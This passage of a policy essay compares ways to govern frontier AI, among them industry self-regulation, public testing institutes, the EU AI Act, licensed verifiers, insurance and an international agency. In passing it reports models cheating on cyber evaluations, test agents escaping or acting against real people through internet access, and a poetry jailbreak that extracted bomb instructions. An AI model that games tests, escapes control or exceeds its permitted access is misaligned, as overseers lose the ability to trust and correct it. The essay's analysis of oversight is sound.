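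It also matters which public interest the group would represent. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A group that worries about biological weapons would use a seat very differently from one that worries about discrimination, so more than one group should probably have a seat. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, and protect funding for assessments of matters such as privacy. Seats alone are weaker than what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, because the other members can outvote a group that has a seat, and the seat doesn't let it take anyone to court.

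Defenders of self-regulation rightly reply that companies can capture government agencies too, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing shows. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all of whom might press a central regulator to protect their jobs. Birhane and colleagues, who are much more critical of the industry, also blame governments. One of their examples is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped draft. By their account, the code became weaker at each stage, until its human rights protections were optional.

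This reply shows that an agency could be captured too, but not that an industry body would be just as good. People have more ways to challenge a captured agency. Journalists can request its records, courts can overturn its decisions, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint its leaders. A private body such as the planned Standards Authority would face few of these checks unless a law required them.

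## Whether the expertise has to come from the industry

A government agency may be easier to challenge than a private body, but that doesn't help much if nobody at the agency understands frontier models. Supporters of industry-run oversight argue that the people who understand them work for AI companies and earn more than a government can pay. How far this is true depends on what the overseer needs to know.

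### Four kinds of expertise

| Expertise | Example of its use | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Working out whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the test was faulty | AI companies, universities, non-profits and a few governments |
| One company's unreleased systems | Knowing how the company trained a model and which test runs nobody monitors | That company, and anyone it lets in |
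| A hazard | Judging whether a model's recipe for anthrax would work | Mostly biologists, security specialists and intelligence agencies |
| Adversarial inspection | Getting round a safeguard, or noticing which file a company left out | Hackers, auditors and investigators, some of them at AI companies |

Insiders have exclusive knowledge only of unreleased systems, and only those of their own employer, so an OpenAI engineer is an outsider at Google. A company can also share this knowledge with outsiders by giving them a login and letting them talk to staff, as Anthropic did with METR. Insiders' strongest claim to special knowledge is therefore mainly a reason to give outsiders access.

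A machine-learning engineer can see that a model has described how to make a pathogen, but may not know whether the method would work. Some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has argued that state-backed evaluators can test models using national security information, which a company's staff would not normally have.

People who are good at building models aren't always good at finding flaws in them. Thomas wants the governors of his proposed industry body to have "adversarial-oversight skills", and thinks an activist investor would suit the job better than an eminent academic. Outsiders have also found tricks that developers missed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes how academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model.

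### Whether governments can hire these people

Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, which Congress does not let civil servants earn, but Britain has hired such people for much less. The Star reports that staff at Britain's AISI, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), roughly a fifth of Thomas's figure. AISI nevertheless has more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

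The institute could not have afforded them at Silicon Valley rates:

- 100 engineers at Thomas's benchmark: $100 million a year
- 100 engineers at the British pay limit: $19.5 million a year
- AISI's whole annual budget: £66 million, or about $88 million

Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some of them call a "tour of duty". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. This shows that governments can hire experts, but a regulator with 1,000 inspectors might not be able to recruit the same way, since the supply of people willing to give up that much money is limited and those who join for a tour of duty eventually leave.

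In the United States, politics has been at least as big an obstacle as pay. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its AI testing centre, CAISI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the department that Burns was out of the job within four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A department official quoted in Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

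His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official said the appointment had always been interim. The head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director, and *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. In mid-August, Khanna was still complaining that CAISI had no permanent director.

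So the government had found a frontier researcher who would work for a public salary, and then got rid of him. The worry about conflicts of interest was reasonable, but Britain dealt with the same worry differently. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining, and the institute kept his expertise. The sale was expensive for him, because the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to as much as $900 billion.

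CAISI's remaining experts have struggled to be heard. Kahn reports that the centre is believed to have lost influence in fights within the administration over who should lead on AI. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. The centre has still done useful work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary guidance that the centre helped write for companies whose agents get out of control during training or testing. But a higher salary wouldn't make up for a director who may leave within months and findings that may not be published.

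### What the British institute can do

AISI's staff spend much of their time attacking models. In May, The Star reported that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and that one team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later.

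Its most striking result came on 1 December 2026, from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no planted way in. The models had no login details and had to take control of the network's research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

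| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that the network had no human defenders, and that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. It told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC also expects models with similar hacking ability that anyone can download to appear during 2027, and users can often remove the safeguards from those.

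This is good evidence that a public body can do difficult frontier testing and quickly turn the results into advice for the people at risk. The body had help from a private security firm, but it didn't need an AI company to run the test.

AISI has strong staff but much weaker access to models. No law requires a company to give it one. In September AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. By October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether this would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had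 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Public experts also make some of the same mistakes as private ones, so moving the work into government changes whom the testers answer to but doesn't make them more careful. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar failures a few weeks earlier. AISI paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designed the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

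### What insiders tend to miss

Experts tend to look for the dangers their field already studies. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation of people, which are similar to the risks companies list in their safety frameworks. These are sensible priorities, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear while jobs, privacy and inequality "go unexamined".

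Developers may also know little about the people a system will affect. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini, who is Black, had earlier found that face-detection software often failed to detect her face. The companies had plenty of machine-learning experts, and checking the error rate for each group took little technical skill, but someone had to think of doing it.

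Experts disagree even within their own field. In the TASTE study of August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled the better one. They estimated that a human judge would match the experts' labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so expertise clearly helps with these judgements.

Adding more experts helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each choose the better proposal 77% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the majority decides:

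- All three are right: 0.77³, or about 46%
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.77² × 0.23, or about 41%
- The majority is right: about 87%

If three reviewers trained together, worked at the same companies and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 77% of the time, no better than one reviewer alone. An overseer that hires only from frontier developers would be somewhere between this case and one where the reviewers' mistakes are independent. It could do better by including a few people who know less about AI but more about hospitals, schools or fraud.

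### Why tests don't settle the question

Disagreement would matter less if experts could simply measure how dangerous a model was. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety as still "relatively immature", even though the companies that fund the Forum have good reason to want people to trust their tests.

One problem is that tests saturate. Once models get everything right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test can still be used to compare the time and cost of an attack, but it can't show how much harder a network the model could break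 into.

Forecasts have gone out of date just as quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the earlier projections. The first estimate implies that task length grows about 2.8-fold a year, and the second about 5.9-fold. An agency that planned its staffing on the first would have been badly unprepared, even though the estimate came from some of the best people in the field.

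The choice of test also affects the answer. The security firm Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none in the top category, although it beat every completed run of another demanding test. It also did better on the hard challenges than the medium ones, which suggests that the labels don't match what is difficult for an AI.

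Many results come without any estimate of their uncertainty. For example, a report might state only that a model had no failures in 100 safety tests. A model that fails 3% of the time would still pass all 100 about once in 20 attempts, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. If people then used that model a million times in similar situations, it would fail about 30,000 times.

The amount of computing power available to testers also matters, since AISI found that letting an agent use more of it changed the agent's measured ability. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may show that a model is good at exploiting the test.

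A model can also change after the test. In October AISI examined biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The precaution worked, but AISI warned that it might stop working if someone trained the model further. A certificate for the original model would be weak evidence about the altered one.

Better measurement would narrow these disagreements. Public institutes from ten members, including Britain, the United States, Kenya and the EU, completed their first shared guidance in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But two experts could accept every number from Zero Energy and still disagree about releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. One might think its safeguards were good enough for public use, and the other might point out that AISI has repeatedly broken through safeguards. They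 would be disagreeing about how much risk the public should bear for a useful product, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

### When AI does more of the checking

AI systems already do some of the work for which experts are scarce. OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack its own training environment, and AISI has used frontier models to check its research platform for setup mistakes. If this continues, a small public agency could inspect far more than its staff could by hand, and the pay gap would matter less.

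Access would then matter more. A company can check its systems with a model it hasn't released, while an agency without access to that model has to use a weaker one. The agency would depend on the industry for tools as well as information. It could use one company's model to inspect another's, though models built in similar ways may miss similar problems.

AI also helps less with judgement than with searching. In the TASTE study, the best model matched the experts' labels only 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Newer models did no better in a November rerun. An agency could reasonably let AI search millions of records for suspicious behaviour, but it should be much slower to let AI decide which safety work is good enough. It would still need experts who could check the AI's work.

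### Bringing expertise into public bodies

Governments have several ways to get the expertise they lack, and each supplies something different.

| Method | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment, in which a company lends its staff | Current technical skill | The staff still have an employer to please |
| Special pay scales | Permanent experts who are loyal to the agency | The best private offers will still be far higher |
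| A levy on the industry | Steady money for salaries and computing | Money doesn't open a company's files |
| Guaranteed access | Knowledge of unreleased systems | It needs a law, strong security and staff who understand what they see |

Secondment is the quickest option, and it suits work such as designing a test that several companies will take. It is poorly suited to inspection, because an engineer on loan from Google shouldn't judge Google or its rivals. Governments can also lend experts to each other. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to exchange staff and share access to models, though the reported White House request in September suggests that politics can make such agreements unreliable.

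Special pay wouldn't have to reach $1 million. Hiring 100 engineers at the British limit would cost about twice CAISI's current budget, still a small sum for a national government. If Congress wanted to pay Thomas's rate of $1 million, a 0.1% levy on $100 billion of computing spending would cover 100 engineers. Thomas proposed his levy for an industry body, but it would work just as well for a public one if the money went there automatically.

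AISI has already partly solved the problems of pay and funding, but access is still its weakest point. A law that guaranteed access would therefore probably add more to British oversight than another 100 engineers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers and offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards. CAISI's priorities should be almost the reverse. It first needs a director who stays and permission to publish, since better access would be wasted if it can't tell anyone what it finds.

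## How other ways of governing AI compare

Expert staff with full access to a model achieve little if nobody can act on what they find. Industry-run oversight has several alternatives, and each gives a different party the power to act. A fair comparison has to consider what the overseer can see, how quickly the rules can change, whether anyone can stop a model, whom the overseer answers to, and whether the oversight covers companies that refuse to join.

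### A regulator that can block a release

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the dangers had been too vague for anything stricter, and that a detailed law might well have missed the real ones. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview changed this. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model or take it off the market.

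Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations. Tying fines to revenue would avoid a major weakness of California's SB 53, whose $1 million penalties are trivial for a large developer.

Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block AI models in fairly narrow circumstances. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, so the proposal no longer covered automated research. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to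 halt the model.

The judge is a sensible protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic understandably wanted one after the government forced two of its models offline in June. But Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents companies have recently disclosed caused harm on this scale. The department would have to convince a judge that a model might soon do something far worse than any AI has done, probably while the company's experts testified that it wouldn't.

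On 30 November Amodei published a broader set of proposals. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules:

- Companies assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the most advanced models.
- Embedded evaluators get employee-level access.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.
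- The government can stop training or release if a model passes certain capability limits and its safeguards haven't kept up.

Covering internal use is a big improvement on rules that apply only at release. The waiting period also shows why Amodei wants a law, since a company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes him calling even a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to require.

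David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has mocked the idea of a federal regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices where people queue for licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation has, but the FAA checks aircraft against detailed engineering standards, and AI has nothing comparable yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a plan that OpenAI published in June, which was much more specific about stopping states from passing their own laws than about how to measure danger or who would measure it. A regulator without good tests would have to block or approve models on weak evidence.

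### The bills in Congress and Australia's plan

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who checks the models and what a developer must do before release.

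| Bill | Who checks the models | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model that meets government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator's approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

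The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve, which would be a lot of responsibility for such a small office.

Another problem is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold before most of the rules applied. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so for much of that time the government would have this power without settled rules for using it.

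The bills are more likely to pass than earlier ones. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want to act, though the White House may resist. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer so far.

Australia's plan is less forceful. The announcement, as Piper Alderman describes it, mentions penalties but no power to block a release. The rules would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, so a company that refused to follow them would have to give up its Australian customers. That should be enough to persuade OpenAI, which has many. A developer with no business in Australia wouldn't have that reason to comply, although its agents could break into an Australian website just as easily.

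### Power without settled rules

The American government can already stop a model without a new law. In June 2026, it used export controls, a legal regime built for physical goods, to issue an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline. According to Anthropic's account, reported by TechCentral, the Amazon researchers whose findings prompted the order had only asked Claude Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic objected that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

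The order took effect overnight without Anthropic's consent, and no other arrangement combines that speed with that much force. But officials relied on another company's researchers to find the problem, and there was no published test Anthropic could pass to get its models back. An order that can stop a dangerous model could also be used just as easily to punish the developer of a safe one for annoying the president. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that the government could now use the same tool against any company that became "inconvenient".

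Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. That may be the best argument for the act. Officials can already stop a model, so a statute specifying when they could do so would restrain the government as well as the companies.

### The EU's law and its code of practice

The EU has had binding rules for large general-purpose models since August 2025. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with about a thousand participants, including AI companies.

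Signing the code is voluntary, but the act still applies to companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025. A company that follows the code has a simpler way of showing that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't sign has to show it by other means. The White House Accord imposes no obligations on companies that don't join it.

The code is also specific in places. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send a first report, whereas OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion.

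From August 2026, the act lets the European Commission test models, ask a company to withdraw one, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with sales of €20 billion:

- Maximum fine: 3% × €20 billion = €600 million
- Average cost of cheating, with a one-in-four chance of the full fine: €150 million

A fine of that size would outweigh a gain of €100 million from cutting a round of tests, but California's penalty would not. The Commission would still have to be willing to impose it on a large American company, and the American government might well retaliate.

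Under the code, companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. *Beyond Training* cites a critic who thinks the AI Act leaves too much of the definition of risk to private companies. It also cites a legal analysis finding that the act covers systems a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical rules for such systems are undeveloped.

### Licensed private verifiers

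In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government decide what results AI companies must achieve and license private firms to make sure they do. Each AI company would have to hire one of these firms. Competition would give the firms a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. They could also pay industry salaries. A firm that did poor work would lose its licence.

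The difficulty is telling which firms do poor work. If the aim is to prevent rare catastrophes, a lenient verifier's record may look fine for years. Suppose that a good verifier's clients have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax verifier's clients have a 2% chance. Over ten years:

- The good verifier has a clean record with a probability of 0.998¹⁰, or about 98%.
- The lax verifier has a clean record with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

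It would therefore be hard to tell which was which from ten years without incident. Thomas makes the related objection that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to check whether the verifiers' results were valid, so it would repeat much of their work.

California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, would have a state commission license verifiers. Companies that passed a verifier's review would get some protection from lawsuits. But participation would be voluntary, and careless companies probably wouldn't take part.

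The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for large developers. Under the July version, as described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, a licensed verifier would judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. This improves on SB 53, which lets the company judge whether its own framework is good enough. The Commerce Department would step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the department could then order a company to suspend even a model used only by the company's own staff.

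Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, likes the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". For catastrophic risks, revoking the licence at that point could be too late. Repeating some of the verifiers' tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factory audits, would be a better way to catch lax ones. Anthropic's June proposal uses a different part of the Gujarat remedy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one.

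### Liability and insurance

A government could also write few rules and hold developers liable for the harm they cause. Liability applies to a company whether or not it has joined an industry body, and a court doesn't need to know in advance which test a developer should have run. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties.

The main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an accident would do $2 trillion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening, and the developer is worth $500 billion:

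- Average harm to everyone: 1% × $2 trillion = $20 billion
- Average loss to the developer: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

If the developer cared only about money, it would spend at most $5 billion to prevent an accident whose total cost averages $20 billion.

Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer that had to pay for accidents would have a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, since someone else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers when the insurer's influence outweighs this effect. Cristian Trout, who wrote it and works for an AI insurance company, finds that insurance is most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than the customers. Businesses tend to underestimate such risks and face little market penalty for doing so.

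Trout doesn't think ordinary insurance would be enough for frontier AI. Insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The law would therefore have to require cover specifically for catastrophes, ideally from a specialist insurer that the developers owned jointly, much as nuclear operators share one. Trout would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, since the risk would stay with the company.

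Thomas is more doubtful. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. That would pay for 0.025% of the damage in the example above. Insurers eventually improved their customers' cybersecurity, but mostly by insisting on familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could probably make a careless developer monitor its test runs. It would find it much harder to judge whether a new model might deceive its developer, and it could stop that model only if the law banned developers from operating without insurance.

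### An international agency

National rules don't bind developers in countries without them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes. It would first test frontier models, then monitor whether countries followed agreed safeguards, and later try out inspections of data centres.

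To put pressure on countries to join, a second treaty would allow imports of the most advanced chips only by countries whose regulation the agency had certified. This might be easier to enforce than nuclear controls, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. Auditors could also check how a data centre was using its chips by sending some of them random puzzles. A chip that failed to solve its puzzle in time might be in use for a secret training run.

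Belfield's September 2024 proposal assumed that progress would keep depending on ever larger training runs. But *Beyond Training* explains that a capability normally requiring 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more computation each time someone ran it. Inspectors looking for giant training runs would miss such a model.

The plan also conflicts with American policy towards China. Belfield would use chips to reward countries for joining. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the United States to block chip shipments to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres. China would have little reason to accept inspections unless the United States offered to relax those controls.

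Belfield accepts that building these institutions could take years or decades. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a quicker option, an international forum led by the United States. Tom Wheeler, the former regulator, has pointed out that international bodies on banking and money laundering succeeded because countries that ignored them faced real consequences. He says a forum without penalties would produce "only a suggestion, not a standard".

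### A study that rated twenty mechanisms

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, compares several of these approaches more systematically, though only for models already in use. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester took twenty mechanisms for governing such models, including output filters, customer identity checks and off switches, and rated each under four scenarios:

- A "lever" is central to what the overseer in that scenario can do.
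- A "supporting" mechanism adds protection but isn't the main tool.
- An "irrelevant" mechanism exists, but the overseer can't govern anything with it.
- A "blocked" mechanism needs something that the scenario rules out.

| Scenario | Levers | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Domestic regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement between countries | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
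| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation came out weakest of the approaches compared, and many of its mechanisms play only a supporting role. Output filters are an example. A national regulator can require every developer in its territory to use them, which gives it a way to change what developers do. Under self-regulation, the big companies would jointly promise to keep filtering their models' answers, which they already do, and the promise would bind only the companies that made it.

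The only tool for self-regulation is letting people read a model's written reasoning. Companies handle this so differently that it would be hard to write a statute that covers them all, but they could agree on a common approach.

The three blocked mechanisms are technical ways of proving facts about a model's use, such as which model produced an answer. Someone independent has to verify the proof, but Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier. Ansari acknowledges that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise the ratings. The planned Standards Authority would accredit auditors, so it might not fit Ansari's definition of self-regulation.

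This choice greatly affects the result. If an independent certifier raised self-regulation's verification ratings to the level Ansari gave agreements between countries, self-regulation would have four levers, twelve supporting mechanisms, four irrelevant ones and none blocked, nearly the same as the agreements. The study is therefore good evidence against industry self-certification, but much weaker evidence against industry rules that an outsider checks.

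There are two other reasons to be cautious about this comparison. A second person checked some of Ansari's ratings of how ready the mechanisms were, but none of the 80 ratings used here. The study is also about models in use, so it doesn't cover the kind of testing in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

Cloud platforms did best, which is the most surprising result. A platform handles every request to the models it hosts, whoever made them. For example, Google's cloud service keeps customers' prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. This is a useful private check that doesn't depend on the developer policing itself. But Google also competes with Anthropic, and no platform can see what people do with a model downloaded to their own machines.

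### The alternatives side by side

| Arrangement | What it can see | How fast it can change | Can it stop a model? | Whom it answers to | Does it reach companies that refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-run oversight | The most, but companies choose what to share | Within days | Only if the company agrees | Managers, boards and fellow members | No |
| Regulator with blocking power | Whatever the law makes companies hand over | Slowly, unless the agency can update its own tests | Yes | Legislators and courts | Yes, if they operate in the country |
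| Improvised federal control | Whatever officials happen to learn | Overnight | Yes | The president, and perhaps a court later | Yes, if they are American |
| EU law with a code | Company documents and incident reports, and models the Commission asks to test | The code more easily than the law | Yes | EU institutions and courts | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |
| Licensed verifiers | Models and files, if the law guarantees access | Quickly, since they design their own tests | Only with a government behind them | The licensing agency, but also paying clients | Yes under the FRONTIER Act, no under SB 813 |
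| Liability and insurance | Insurers' inspections, and evidence in court after an accident | Premiums quickly, case law slowly | Rarely | Courts and the insurer's owners | Yes, if a court can reach them |
| International agency | Countries' reports, and data centres that it inspects | Very slowly | Only through its member governments | Member governments | Only if their governments join |

A supervised self-regulatory organisation would combine much of the top row's knowledge and speed with a regulator's power to stop a model.

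### What supporters would combine

Few people, including the heads of AI companies, want to rely on just one of these arrangements. Amodei has said that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He would accept testing by either a government agency or licensed private firms, and he also wants liability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards while Congress works on a law, and democratic governments to seek an international agreement afterwards.

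Supporters of the other models make similar concessions. Fathom accepts a single public standard for all verifiers. Trout thinks insurance needs a government mandate to do much good. Thomas would let outside auditors work under his self-regulatory organisation, which he thinks could strengthen liability law. Belfield's proposed agency would depend on national regulators to enforce its safeguards.

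The clearest opposition comes from people who think these approaches are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Even a ban would need a regulator, and Kyler (2026) notes in *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* that Casar's bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would create a federal department of AI and pause advanced development until the department had safeguards in place.

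A harder disagreement is over what companies should get in return for accepting oversight. They have mainly sought relief from state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on several subjects it covered, but none of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has been inconsistent on this. Its draft bill would override some state laws, but weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further.

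Protection from lawsuits is the other possible reward. SB 813 and some proposals for private governance offer it to companies that pass verification. Amodei opposes it, saying that complying with a safety law shouldn't excuse a company that was careless. A voluntary scheme may need such a reward to attract members, but if a verifier approved a dangerous model by mistake, the people the model hurt could lose their chance of compensation. A compulsory scheme doesn't need to attract members, so there is much less reason for it to offer this protection.
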